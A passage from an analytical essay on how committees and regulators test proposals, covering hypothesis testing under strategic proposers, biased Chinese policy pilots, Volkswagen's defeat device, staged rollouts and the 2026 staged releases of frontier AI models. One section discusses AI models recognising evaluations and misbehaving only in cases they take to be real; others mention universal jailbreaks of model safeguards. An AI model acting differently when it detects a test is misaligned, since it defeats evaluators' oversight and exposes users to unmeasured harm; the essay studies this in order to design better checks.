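Proposers also choose how ambitious a plan to put forward, and this affects how much they want the veto holder to know. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) represents policies as points on a line, with the present policy at 0 and the proposer's favourite at 1. For the benefit rules, 0 might stand for today's system, 1 for a formula that decides every claim, and negative numbers for giving caseworkers more discretion than they have now. Neither side knows where on the line the veto holder's own best policy lies, but the proposer can design a study to find out. The veto holder's loss grows with the square of a policy's distance from its best policy, so it accepts any policy between 0 and twice its best estimate of where that policy lies.

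Kim and colleagues find that a proposer who dislikes risk needs at most a yes-or-no study, which shows whether the veto holder's preferred point is above some cutoff. If the veto holder is certain to want some movement in the proposer's direction, the proposer reveals nothing. The proposer runs the study only when there is a high enough chance that the veto holder would be better off moving the other way.

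Suppose the veto holder's best point is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the proposer's losses also grow with the square of the distance. The best estimate is then 0, so without a study the veto holder refuses any change. The proposer's best study shows only whether the point is above −1/3. The point is above −1/3 two times in three, and learning this raises the veto holder's estimate to 1/3, so it accepts a policy at 2/3. If the veto holder had learned its exact best point, it would have accepted that policy only one time in three. The study doubles the chance of acceptance by grouping cases where the veto holder should accept with cases where it should refuse.

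The veto holder gains nothing on average, because a policy at twice its best estimate is worth as much to it as no change. If the veto holder's best point were between −0.2 and 1, the proposer would reveal nothing and propose 0.8, and the veto holder would accept. So when a proposer with broadly similar aims reveals nothing, there may still be something worth finding out, and the veto holder may gain more from its own study than from any the proposer offers to commission.

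### Which proposals enter the test

The share of good proposals, which the calculations so far have treated as fixed, depends on the test because proposers decide whether to submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with drug companies that know whether their drugs work and a regulator that does not. A trial costs $10 million. Useless drugs pass it 5 per cent of the time, and effective ones 80 per cent.

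If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect 0.05 × 100 − 10, or a loss of $5 million, so it stays out and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect to gain 0.05 × 1,000 − 10, or $40 million, from the same trial, so it enters. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, then on average one useless drug passes by luck for every 0.8 effective drugs that pass, and 56 per cent of approved drugs are useless.

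A trial deters companies from testing useless drugs only if its false positive rate is below its cost divided by the value of approval. In the billion-dollar case, the rate has to be below 1 per cent. Bates and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to simplified versions of the standards used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve drugs. They assume a company spends $50 million on trials. The table shows what the company could expect to gain or lose by testing a drug it knew to be useless.

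| Standard of evidence | Chance that a useless drug passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant results in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter pass mark | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| A significant result in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

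The usual two-trial standard deters bluffing for all but the most lucrative drugs. The loosest standard does not deter it, and the FDA has occasionally approved a drug on that kind of evidence. For example, it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial with a significant result and one without. These figures probably overstate the temptation to bluff, because a company caught selling a useless drug risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and insurers may not pay much for a drug with thin evidence.

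Companies also seldom know for certain that a drug is useless, which makes deterrence harder. In the $100 million example, a trial is worth the money if the drug has at least a 6.7 per cent chance of working. If every drug tested had that chance, 47 per cent of those approved would be useless, even though the same trial deters any company that is sure its drug doesn't work. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) infer from a company's decision to run a trial how confident it must be that its drug works. Companies that dislike risk want better odds before they pay for a trial, so the regulator can infer more from their decision to run one.

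Too strict a standard deters companies from seeking approval for effective drugs that would earn little, as *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows in a model where companies choose the size of their trials. The regulator never hears of these drugs, so its records understate how many effective drugs the standard keeps out. In this model, the best standard is never stricter than the one at which a company would just break even on a drug no better than existing treatments, because a stricter one would keep out more good drugs but no more bad ones.

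Hossain and colleagues put that break-even standard at a false positive rate between 10 and 20 per cent for a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion. Under the costs that Bates and colleagues assume, it would be 1 per cent. The figures differ mostly because Hossain and colleagues include research and development, which brings the typical fixed cost of a cancer drug to about $650 million. But a company that has already developed and shelved a drug cannot recover its research money, whether or not it gambles on the drug. The lower cost therefore seems the better guide to deterring bluffs, while the higher one matters for whether companies develop drugs for small markets at all.

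Entry would be a much bigger problem for the benefit committee, because an AI system could write a thousand sets of rules overnight at almost no cost. If all were useless and the government paid for the trials, about 25 would pass trials with a 2.5 per cent false positive rate.

### Matching the permission to the evidence

Bates and colleagues propose that the regulator limit a proposer's gain from a pass according to the strength of the evidence. They measure evidence with an *e-value*, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the proposal is bad. A bad proposal has at most a one in 20 chance of scoring 20 or more by luck. The regulator caps the proposer's profit at the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value. Since a bad proposal's score averages at most 1, its proposer can't expect to get back more than the trial cost and has no reason to enter.

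The simplest e-value comes from a pass-or-fail test. If useless drugs pass 5 per cent of the time, a pass can count as 20 and a failure as 0, so useless drugs average 0.05 × 20 = 1. After a $10 million trial, a pass would allow up to $200 million in profit. A company that hoped to earn $1 billion could instead choose a test with a 1 per cent false positive rate, where a pass counts as 100.

The regulator can let the company choose the test. Bates and colleagues prove that a company with an effective drug does best by choosing the most powerful test whose false positive rate equals the trial's cost divided by the profit at stake. The regulator needs to know what the trial cost, but not how large the market is or what share of drugs are useless. Companies with effective drugs need not lose much, because e-values from independent data multiply. Two independent batches of data with e-values of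 20 each have a combined e-value of 400, so a somewhat larger trial can raise the cap above anything the company could earn.

The FDA does not cap profits, and a profit cap may seem odd for a ministry or an AI system that makes none. A legislature could instead limit the permission itself, for example by capping the number of claims handled under the new rules, with a higher cap for stronger evidence.

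In practice, proposers also watch the data come in and can stop when the results look good. With an ordinary test, checking for significance after each fifth of the data and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive from 5 to about 14 per cent. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, solve this problem with an *e-process*, a running score that is a valid e-value no matter when or why the proposer stops.

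Chugg and colleagues also show how a regulator can grant rewards in instalments. A bad proposal's running score has at most a 1/2 chance of ever reaching 2, a 1/4 chance of reaching 4 and a 1/8 chance of reaching 8. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could allow $2 million of profit when the score first reaches 2, another $4 million at 4 and another $64 million at 8. A bad proposal would earn at most 2/2 + 4/4 + 64/8 = $10 million on average, which only covers the entry cost. The regulator does not take instalments back if later data look worse, so a veto holder worried about slow harms would want a separate power to withdraw permission.

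*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) suggests another approach, offering several tests with different stakes. For example, a company might pay $50 million to take a test that an ineffective drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and earn $200 million if its drug passes. Or it might pay $10 million to take a test with a 1 per cent chance, and earn $100 million. With the same amount of data, the first test passes 80 per cent of effective drugs and the second about 56 per cent. A company does better with the first offer if it gives its drug more than about a 33 per cent chance of working, and with the second if it puts the chance between about 16 and 33 per cent. If the chance is lower, it does better to take neither.

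The companies' choices show how confident they are, and the weaker candidates take the stricter test. Shi, Wainwright and Bates prove that a regulator with a well-designed menu can make as few errors as one who knew each company's beliefs, at almost no extra cost. The regulator gets the full benefit only if it can set both the entry price and the reward, and many veto holders control neither.

These schemes all depend on the trial's data showing how the proposal would perform outside the trial. A cap on profits does not stop a proposer from picking the easiest sites or making a special effort during the trial.

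### Favourable sites and extra effort in China

China has run far more policy trials of this kind than most countries. Since the 1980s its ministries have tried out policies in selected places before the central government decides whether to adopt them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 of these experiments, begun by 98 central ministries and commissions between 1980 and 2020. About 54 per cent became national policy. Local officials ran the trials and had a strong interest in good results. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3 per cent increase in an official's probability of promotion, while a failed one brought no comparable benefit.

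The central planning commission's own principles called for representative test sites. Yet in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out, which random selection would have produced about half the time. Wang and Yang considered several innocent explanations, including that complicated policies need capable local governments and that ministries had already settled on a policy and wanted a showcase rather than a test. They found evidence against both. The skew was slightly greater for simple policies than for complicated ones, and it was greater where national adoption was still uncertain.

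Political motives accounted for nearly half of the skew. Local leaders with better prospects of promotion entered their areas in more experiments. Ministers also favoured provinces where they had worked. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, their ministry gave that province 28.8 per cent more experiments.

Local governments then worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. Counties spent about 5 per cent more than usual in the relevant policy area during an experiment, and the increase was larger where leaders had more to gain. Counties that adopted a policy when it went national made no such increase.

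The central government could have allowed for all this when it read the results. To test whether it did, Wang and Yang looked at strokes of luck unrelated to a policy's merits. Some counties earned more from land sales during a trial because of interest rates and the slope of their land. If a county's land revenue doubled for these reasons, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. A change of local leader that raised career incentives by one standard deviation made adoption 7.1 points more likely. The central government was apparently crediting policies with results that came from local luck and leaders' ambition.

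The effects of these policies on local economic growth were 74 per cent smaller after national adoption than in the trials. Some of that drop is probably because pilots often become less effective at scale, and the figure does not distinguish this from the effects of biased site selection and extra effort during the trials. The later journal version, Wang and Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025), reaches the same main conclusions about sites, effort and how the central government interpreted the results.

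A reform of county budgets shows how misleading a test can be when its sites are unrepresentative. The reform gave counties more control over money by putting them directly under their provincial governments, and more than 1,100 counties tried it between 2003 and 2013. The first counties were much richer than the rest, and counties like them grew faster under the reform. Later rounds moved to poorer counties, whose growth suffered. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out across the country. The experiment ended in 2015 without national adoption, but a government that had decided after the first two years would have seen results mostly from counties that gained.

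Wang and Yang did not ask whether China would have done better without experiments. It may well have done worse. Even a slanted trial can expose a policy that fails in the most favourable conditions, and 46 per cent of these experiments never led to a national policy.

### Proposers that recognise a test

Volkswagen built diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Carmakers cannot sell a car in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified its emissions. For diesel cars, the evidence came from laboratories that ran the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise the test, and then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount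 of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratories measured correctly, and repeating the test would have given the same result. But the results applied to the road only if cars behaved there as they did on rollers, and Volkswagen had deliberately designed its cars not to.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled some of the cars. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it could explain the results. The researchers and regulators could catch the company without understanding its software, because the researchers used a measurement it had not prepared for and the regulators could refuse certification.

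AI models can recognise tests without being programmed to. According to system cards from 2026, the safety reports that AI companies publish with their major models, models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, and this can affect how they behave. Recognition alone is not evidence of cheating, because a model may behave just as it would have anyway, but it does make a good result less reassuring.

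Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of test cases as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5 per cent of the cases it takes to be real. Evaluators will see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of cases. If the model takes all ordinary use to be real, its users will see misbehaviour in 5 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluators' figure more precise but no closer to the rate that users see. Evaluators cannot fix this just by discarding the cases in which the model remarks that it is probably in a test, because it may notice without writing anything down.

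The benefit committee would face this problem if the AI system that wrote the rules also applied them. If the system could tell which offices were in the trial, it might handle their claims more carefully, either because somebody wanted it to pass or because its training had rewarded doing well on tests.

### Taking back control of the test

The committee cannot judge several hundred weighted criteria, but it can insist on deciding what the trial measures, where it takes place and what counts as a pass. This removes most of the proposer's freedom to design a test that bad proposals often pass. The committee will still need technical advice, which should come from people who gain nothing if the committee accepts the rules.

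A lottery, rather than central officials, should choose the sites, because it protects the committee from its own side's preferences as well as the proposer's. In the Chinese experiments, centrally assigned sites were closer to representative than volunteer sites, but ministers showed favouritism almost entirely through assignment.

The people who count the mistakes should not depend on the proposer for their pay or their next contract. But independent doctors would not have corrected the Chinese results, because richer places and bigger budgets produced real improvements, which those doctors would also have recorded. The committee therefore also needs a record of what went into the trial. If the trial offices had more staff or money per claim than the national plan provides, the committee should discount the result or repeat the trial on an ordinary budget.

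Making a test hard to distinguish from ordinary work is the best protection against a proposer that can recognise tests. Soon after Volkswagen's admission, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under more realistic driving conditions, and declined to describe them in advance. For the benefit rules, the committee could wait until the system has decided the claims, then have somebody draw a random sample from every office using the rules and send it to the doctors, so the system could not detect which decisions would count. Only the choice of cases has to stay secret, and the committee should still publish the pass mark and its definition of a mistake, because proposers with good plans need to know what they have to achieve before they spend money on a trial.

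Secret sampling works only if the committee keeps drawing claims after it has accepted the rules, because a proposer that knows when the checks will end can behave well only until then.

None of these measures discourages a proposer from submitting bad plans in the hope that one will pass by luck. The proposer must also have something to lose. In the billion-dollar drug example, suppose each company also pays a $43 million deposit, refunded only if its drug passes. A company with a useless drug loses the deposit 95 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $40.9 million, slightly more than the $40 million it could otherwise expect to gain. A company with an effective drug loses it 20 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $8.6 million, and still expects to make about $780 million.

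Deposits work less well for small or cautious proposers, who may keep a good plan to themselves rather than risk the money. An AI system has no money to lose, so the company or ministry that submits its proposals would have to pay the deposit. The submitter would then have a reason to screen the system's thousand sets of rules before asking the committee to test any of them.

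## Staged rollouts

A pilot comes before the veto holder's decision, whereas a staged rollout splits that decision into steps. The committee might let the new benefit rules decide 300 claims, then 3,000, then 30,000, then 300,000, and then the rest of the two million that people will make over the next two years. After each step it can continue, wait or stop. Fewer people suffer before somebody notices that the rules are bad, and some claimants benefit from the start if they are good.

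### How a rollout works

The list of steps is called the *exposure ladder*. Steps usually differ in size, but they can also differ in difficulty. The committee could begin with claimants who have one well-documented condition and later add people whose illness comes and goes.

The committee should set a measure and a *stopping rule* for each step before it begins. It might decide to halt if the independent doctors would reverse significantly more decisions than under the old rules, or if they find a single disaster, such as a claimant who ends up in hospital because of a plainly wrong refusal. After each step, the committee must wait before starting the next, so that slow harms have time to appear.

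Somebody must also have the power to halt the rollout, and should lose nothing by using it. If the next step starts unless somebody objects, a late report lets the rollout continue unexamined. Requiring somebody to first sign a statement that the last step met its rule means that a late report stops the rollout instead.

A rollout requires a smaller carry-over assumption than a pilot. A committee that goes straight from two regional offices to the whole country has to assume that staff, lawyers, computers and tribunals will behave at full scale as they did in the trial. After 300,000 claims, it has to assume this only for a programme about six times as large, with ordinary staff and lawyers who have had time to study the criteria.

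Expanding Bangladesh's migration loans in a few steps between the pilots and full scale might have exposed their failure sooner, but only with a comparison group. The committee can get one by drawing lots for the order in which offices switch, a design statisticians call a stepped-wedge trial.

### What to conclude from a clean record

Suppose the rules decide 3,000 claims without a disaster. If each claim has a probability p of ending in disaster, the chance of no disasters in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of no disasters solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3.0. This is the *rule of three*: after n cases with no bad event, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 claims, that is 1 in 1,000.

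For 3,000 claims, 3/n is one in 1,000. The clean record is therefore consistent with as many as 2,000 disasters among two million claimants, though the true number may well be zero.

Later steps narrow the range. The table gives the chance that each step will reveal at least one disaster, for three possible rates.

| Claims in the step | Rate of 1 in 1,000 (2,000 disasters nationally) | 1 in 10,000 (200 nationally) | 1 in 100,000 (20 nationally) |
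|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 30,000 | almost certain | 95% | 26% |
| 300,000 | almost certain | almost certain | 95% |

The committee can use the same arithmetic to decide how fast to expand the rollout. After n claims without a disaster, a next step of g × n claims could bring up to 3g disasters on average. At any stage of the rollout, a step ten times as large as everything before it could therefore bring up to 30 disasters on average, while a step that doubles the total could bring up to three. Getting from 3,000 claims to two million takes three of the large steps or ten doublings. With a six-month wait for each step, the large steps would take a year and a half and the doublings would take five years.

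All this assumes that somebody can tell which disasters the rules caused. Some disability claimants will go to hospital under any rules, so for harms like this the committee has to compare rates between offices that have switched and those that have not.

### Checking the data repeatedly

People running a rollout will want to make that comparison often. Each extra look is another chance to be misled, as it is for proposers who stop a trial when the results look good. If they apply the usual 5 per cent test every week for a year, they have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference at some point, even when the two sets of rules are equally accurate. About half of these false signals would make the new rules look worse, and a committee that halted the rollout for each one would block many good plans.

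Sequential limits correct for this by requiring a bigger difference at each look than a single test would, which keeps the chance of a false signal over the whole series at 5 per cent. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same strict standard at every look. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed starting with a much stricter standard and relaxing it as data accumulate.

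Suppose caseworkers get 10 per cent of decisions wrong, and the doctors compare the two sets of rules five times, after every 660 claims per group. The table shows how many percentage points worse the new rules would have to look before the committee halted the rollout.

| Claims per group so far | Usual test, uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
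| 1,320 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,980 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2,640 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3,300 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Chance of a false signal in either direction | 14% | 5% | 5% |

O'Brien and Fleming's limits guard well against a proposer who wants to announce success early but poorly against early harm, because the new rules could get 17 per cent of the first decisions wrong without triggering a halt. The committee can use different limits for halting and expanding. A needless pause of a month usually does less harm than a missed disaster, so the committee can tolerate more false alarms when it decides whether to halt than when it decides whether to expand. If it wants to check the results whenever it likes, it can use a running score built from e-values.

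### Driverless cars

When the worst harm is rare, no practical test can rule it out before the public is exposed. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much testing driverless cars would need in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

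Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish that driverless cars were safe before people began using them. The remaining evidence had to come from use, so the order of the rollout stages matters. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has progressed furthest through these stages.

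Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

That distance is close to RAND's figure, but it does not settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles apply only to a fleet with no fatal crash. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and one person died in January 2025 when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars that included an empty Waymo. Injuries are a better measure because they are about 70 times as common. At the national rate that RAND used, 270 million miles would bring roughly 200 injuries, so chance can't explain a gap of 82 per cent. We still have to assume that cars which injure fewer people also kill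 fewer, and that Waymo chose a fair comparison when it analysed its own record.

Waymo added freeways to its public service only in late 2025, so most of its record comes from slower roads. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but a week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

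California withdrew permission only for freeway driving, the step where things had gone wrong. Millions of good miles at 30 miles an hour are weak evidence of how a car will handle a closed lane at 65, and the freeway incidents gave little reason to stop taxis on city streets. California also acted on near misses. A regulator that waits for deaths will learn about a dangerous step slowly and after great harm, while incidents such as cars driving into closed roads can reveal the fault before it kills anyone.

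### What happened when CrowdStrike skipped the stages

Some faults affect so many machines that even a very short staged rollout would catch them. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines had begun cancelling flights and hospitals had begun cancelling appointments.

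CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it treated this update as content, a description of new threats for the program to look for, and sent it to everyone at once. Automated checks had missed the fault, and earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble.

The fault crashed nearly every machine that loaded the file, so sending it to 100 computers and waiting ten minutes would have revealed it. CrowdStrike had reason to hurry because customers are exposed to a new kind of attack until the update arrives, but a ten-minute delay would have added very little risk. The company has since begun releasing these updates in stages as well.

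### The limited releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6

In 2026 two AI companies released models in stages because the models were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Defenders can use that ability to repair systems, and attackers can use it to break into them.

*Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws. Anthropic said that before it could offer models of this class to everyone, it needed safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs, but it did not say how well those safeguards would have to work.

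On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic had not yet developed strong enough safeguards for a general release. One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and described the safeguards as now robust enough. Bounty hunters had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a way round the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a short trial.

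Fable 5 was publicly available for three days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

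The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor because weaker public models could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

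OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies, each approved by the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Other companies could not apply, and OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* gave no date for a general release.

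OpenAI published criteria for how dangerous a model is. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model reached the company's "High" threshold for cyber capability, which brings extra safeguards, but not "Critical". A model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. These thresholds classify a model, but neither OpenAI nor the government publicly said which result would end the preview or cancel the release.

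The preview ended after CAISI had run more tests and OpenAI's experts had answered officials' questions in Washington. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had given its approval, but a White House official said that companies need no permission and that nobody had granted any. The executive order behind the process created only a voluntary review of up to 30 days, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

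### Testing or only waiting

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the preview was meant to test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Twenty companies doing ordinary work can answer the second question, at least for companies like themselves. They can hardly answer the first, because OpenAI and the government had picked users who would not try to misuse the model, and even a million harmless requests would not show how much criminals could do with it.

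Hired attackers also tested for misuse, but they didn't need the preview to do it. Four private organisations had started on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview began. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards too, and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The institute had help that real attackers lack, such as the exact wording of the policies and immediate feedback from the filters. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak the institute reported, and went ahead with the release even though the institute expected to find more.

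OpenAI argued for going ahead because a serious attack takes many successful steps, the company watches for suspicious accounts, and broad access also helps defenders. This may be correct. Still, if OpenAI had promised to wait until testers could go 100 hours without finding a new universal jailbreak, outsiders could have seen whether the model passed. Without such a rule, the same findings were compatible with releasing, delaying or cancelling the model.

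The government stopped Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow, and about four weeks later it raised no public objection to GPT-5.6, whose testers had found universal jailbreaks. The testers had different amounts of time and access, so the comparison doesn't show which model was safer. But it suggests that the government wasn't applying a common stopping rule, and Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

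Delay can be useful even if nothing is tested during it. While only defenders had Mythos Preview, they could repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have found with it later. This reduces L, the loss from a bad release, but doesn't change p, the probability that the release is good. If repairs cut L from 100 to 60 while G stays at 60, the acceptance threshold falls from 0.625 to 0.5. The software developer Simon Willison thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off for keeping everyone else out.

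How far L actually fell is uncertain. After 10,000 flaws are found, they must be checked, reported and repaired, and Anthropic says this work has become the bottleneck. Anthropic also expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so defenders had limited time.

The least restricted versions have never reached the general public. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the November 2026 version, access is still limited to vetted organisations. That restriction has become a lasting one, and the public release depends on the safeguards on the Fable models. Fable 5 went from about 200 vetted organisations to everyone in a single step. Anthropic could have tested the safeguards in stages by giving the model first to 10,000 randomly chosen subscribers, then to 100,000, and counting how many attempts at misuse there were and how many succeeded. Randomly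 chosen subscribers would include a few people with bad intentions, whereas vetted partners should not.

### Harms that appear too late

Some harms begin only when enough people are using a plan. Suppose a benefit system handles a million claims a year, the old rules lead to five appeals per 100 claims and the new ones to eight, and the tribunals can hear 60,000 appeals a year. The old rules produce 50,000 appeals a year. A rollout stage that moves 300,000 claims to the new rules raises the total to 59,000, and nobody waits longer than before. Full adoption raises it to 80,000, and the backlog then grows by 20,000 appeals every year.

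The committee could foresee this threshold by tracking appeals per claim, which rise from the first step, and comparing the projected total with what the tribunals can handle. But it can only do this for limits it has thought of. A self-interested proposer can also create a threshold deliberately by behaving well until the last step, which is another reason to keep sampling claims at random afterwards.

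A staged rollout can also miss harms that are slow to appear. Suppose wrong refusals that lead to disaster take a year on average to do so, with the risk constant over time, and the committee waits three months between steps. It will see only about 22 per cent of the disasters before it has to decide. A clean record in 3,000 claims is then no stronger as evidence than a clean record in about 660 claims whose outcomes are all known. It is consistent with up to about 9,000 disasters among two million claimants, instead of 2,000. If the rollout also doubles every three months, 16 times as many people will be under the new rules by the time a typical disaster from the first step is discovered.

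Waiting longer between stages lets the committee catch harms that take a year to appear. For harms that take fifteen years, such as the gradual loss of caseworkers who know how to judge a difficult claim, the committee would need to find an early sign.

### Pressure to continue

A plan is harder to stop once it is partly in place. Offices have retrained their staff, claimants have come to expect decisions in six weeks, and the officials who approved the last step would have to explain why they were stopping. OpenAI began its preview by announcing plans for a general release within weeks, which made it awkward to delay or cancel that release because of a test result.

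Part of this pressure is rational. Suppose the committee still thinks the benefit rules are only 50 per cent likely to be good, which is below its original threshold of 0.625, and that abandoning them midway would mean a loss of 40. Continuing is then better if pG − (1 − p)L is more than −40. With G = 60 and L = 100, that means p above (100 − 40)/160, or 0.375. The committee should therefore continue a plan it would have refused at the start, even though it has learned nothing in the plan's favour.

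A proposer can exploit a staged rollout by scheduling the expensive changes early. If the first step includes closing the old computer system and letting experienced caseworkers go, the committee will find it very expensive to stop after the second step. To prevent this, the committee can keep the old system in place, and pay for both systems, until the last step has passed. It can also write the stopping rule into the original approval and give someone who had no part in that approval the power to stop the rollout.

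## Reversibility requirements

A committee can keep the old system running until the last stage of a rollout has passed. It can go further and accept the new benefit rules only if the country could still return to caseworkers' decisions years later. The *reversal cost* is what that return would take, including irreversible losses such as a claimant's lost home.

A committee that can undo a mistake needs less confidence before it accepts a proposal. But reversibility is no evidence that the rules are good, because bad rules can be as easy to repeal as good ones.

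### How the ability to undo lowers the threshold

With a gain of 60 from good rules and a loss of 100 from bad ones, the committee's acceptance threshold was 0.625. Now suppose that somebody notices bad rules in time with probability d, and that undoing them reduces the loss from 100 to 5. The expected loss from bad rules is then 5d + 100(1 − d). If d is 0.9, the expected loss is 14.5 and the threshold falls to 14.5/(14.5 + 60), or about 0.19. If d is only 0.3, the expected loss is 71.5 and the threshold is about 0.54.

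The table gives the threshold for other reversal costs.

| Reversal cost | 90% chance of noticing in time | 60% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

When the chance of noticing a problem is 30 per cent, even a free reversal would barely change the threshold. Doubling that chance would lower the threshold to 0.42. So a promise that the committee can switch the rules off at any time is worth little unless somebody will know when to do it. People would notice longer waiting times within weeks, but they might never notice a fault that affects one claim in 10,000.

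The committee may also reverse good rules by mistake. If it did so one time in five, the average gain from good rules would fall from 60 to 47, and the lowest threshold in the table would rise from 0.19 to 0.24.

A weak test is more useful when the committee can undo its decision. If only one proposal in ten is good, a proposal that passes the 80/20 test, which passes 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, has a 0.31 chance of being good. That is far too low for adopting a proposal the committee can't undo, but it is enough if undoing the proposal costs 5 and somebody would notice a failure nine times in ten.

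### When to wait and when to try

If a decision is irreversible, a committee may do better to wait even when the proposal is above its threshold. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for developing wilderness. An owner cannot restore the land after building on it, but an owner who waits can still build later if people turn out to value the wilderness less than expected.

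Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. The OECD uses the term *quasi-option value* for the value of what a decision-maker learns by delaying an irreversible commitment.

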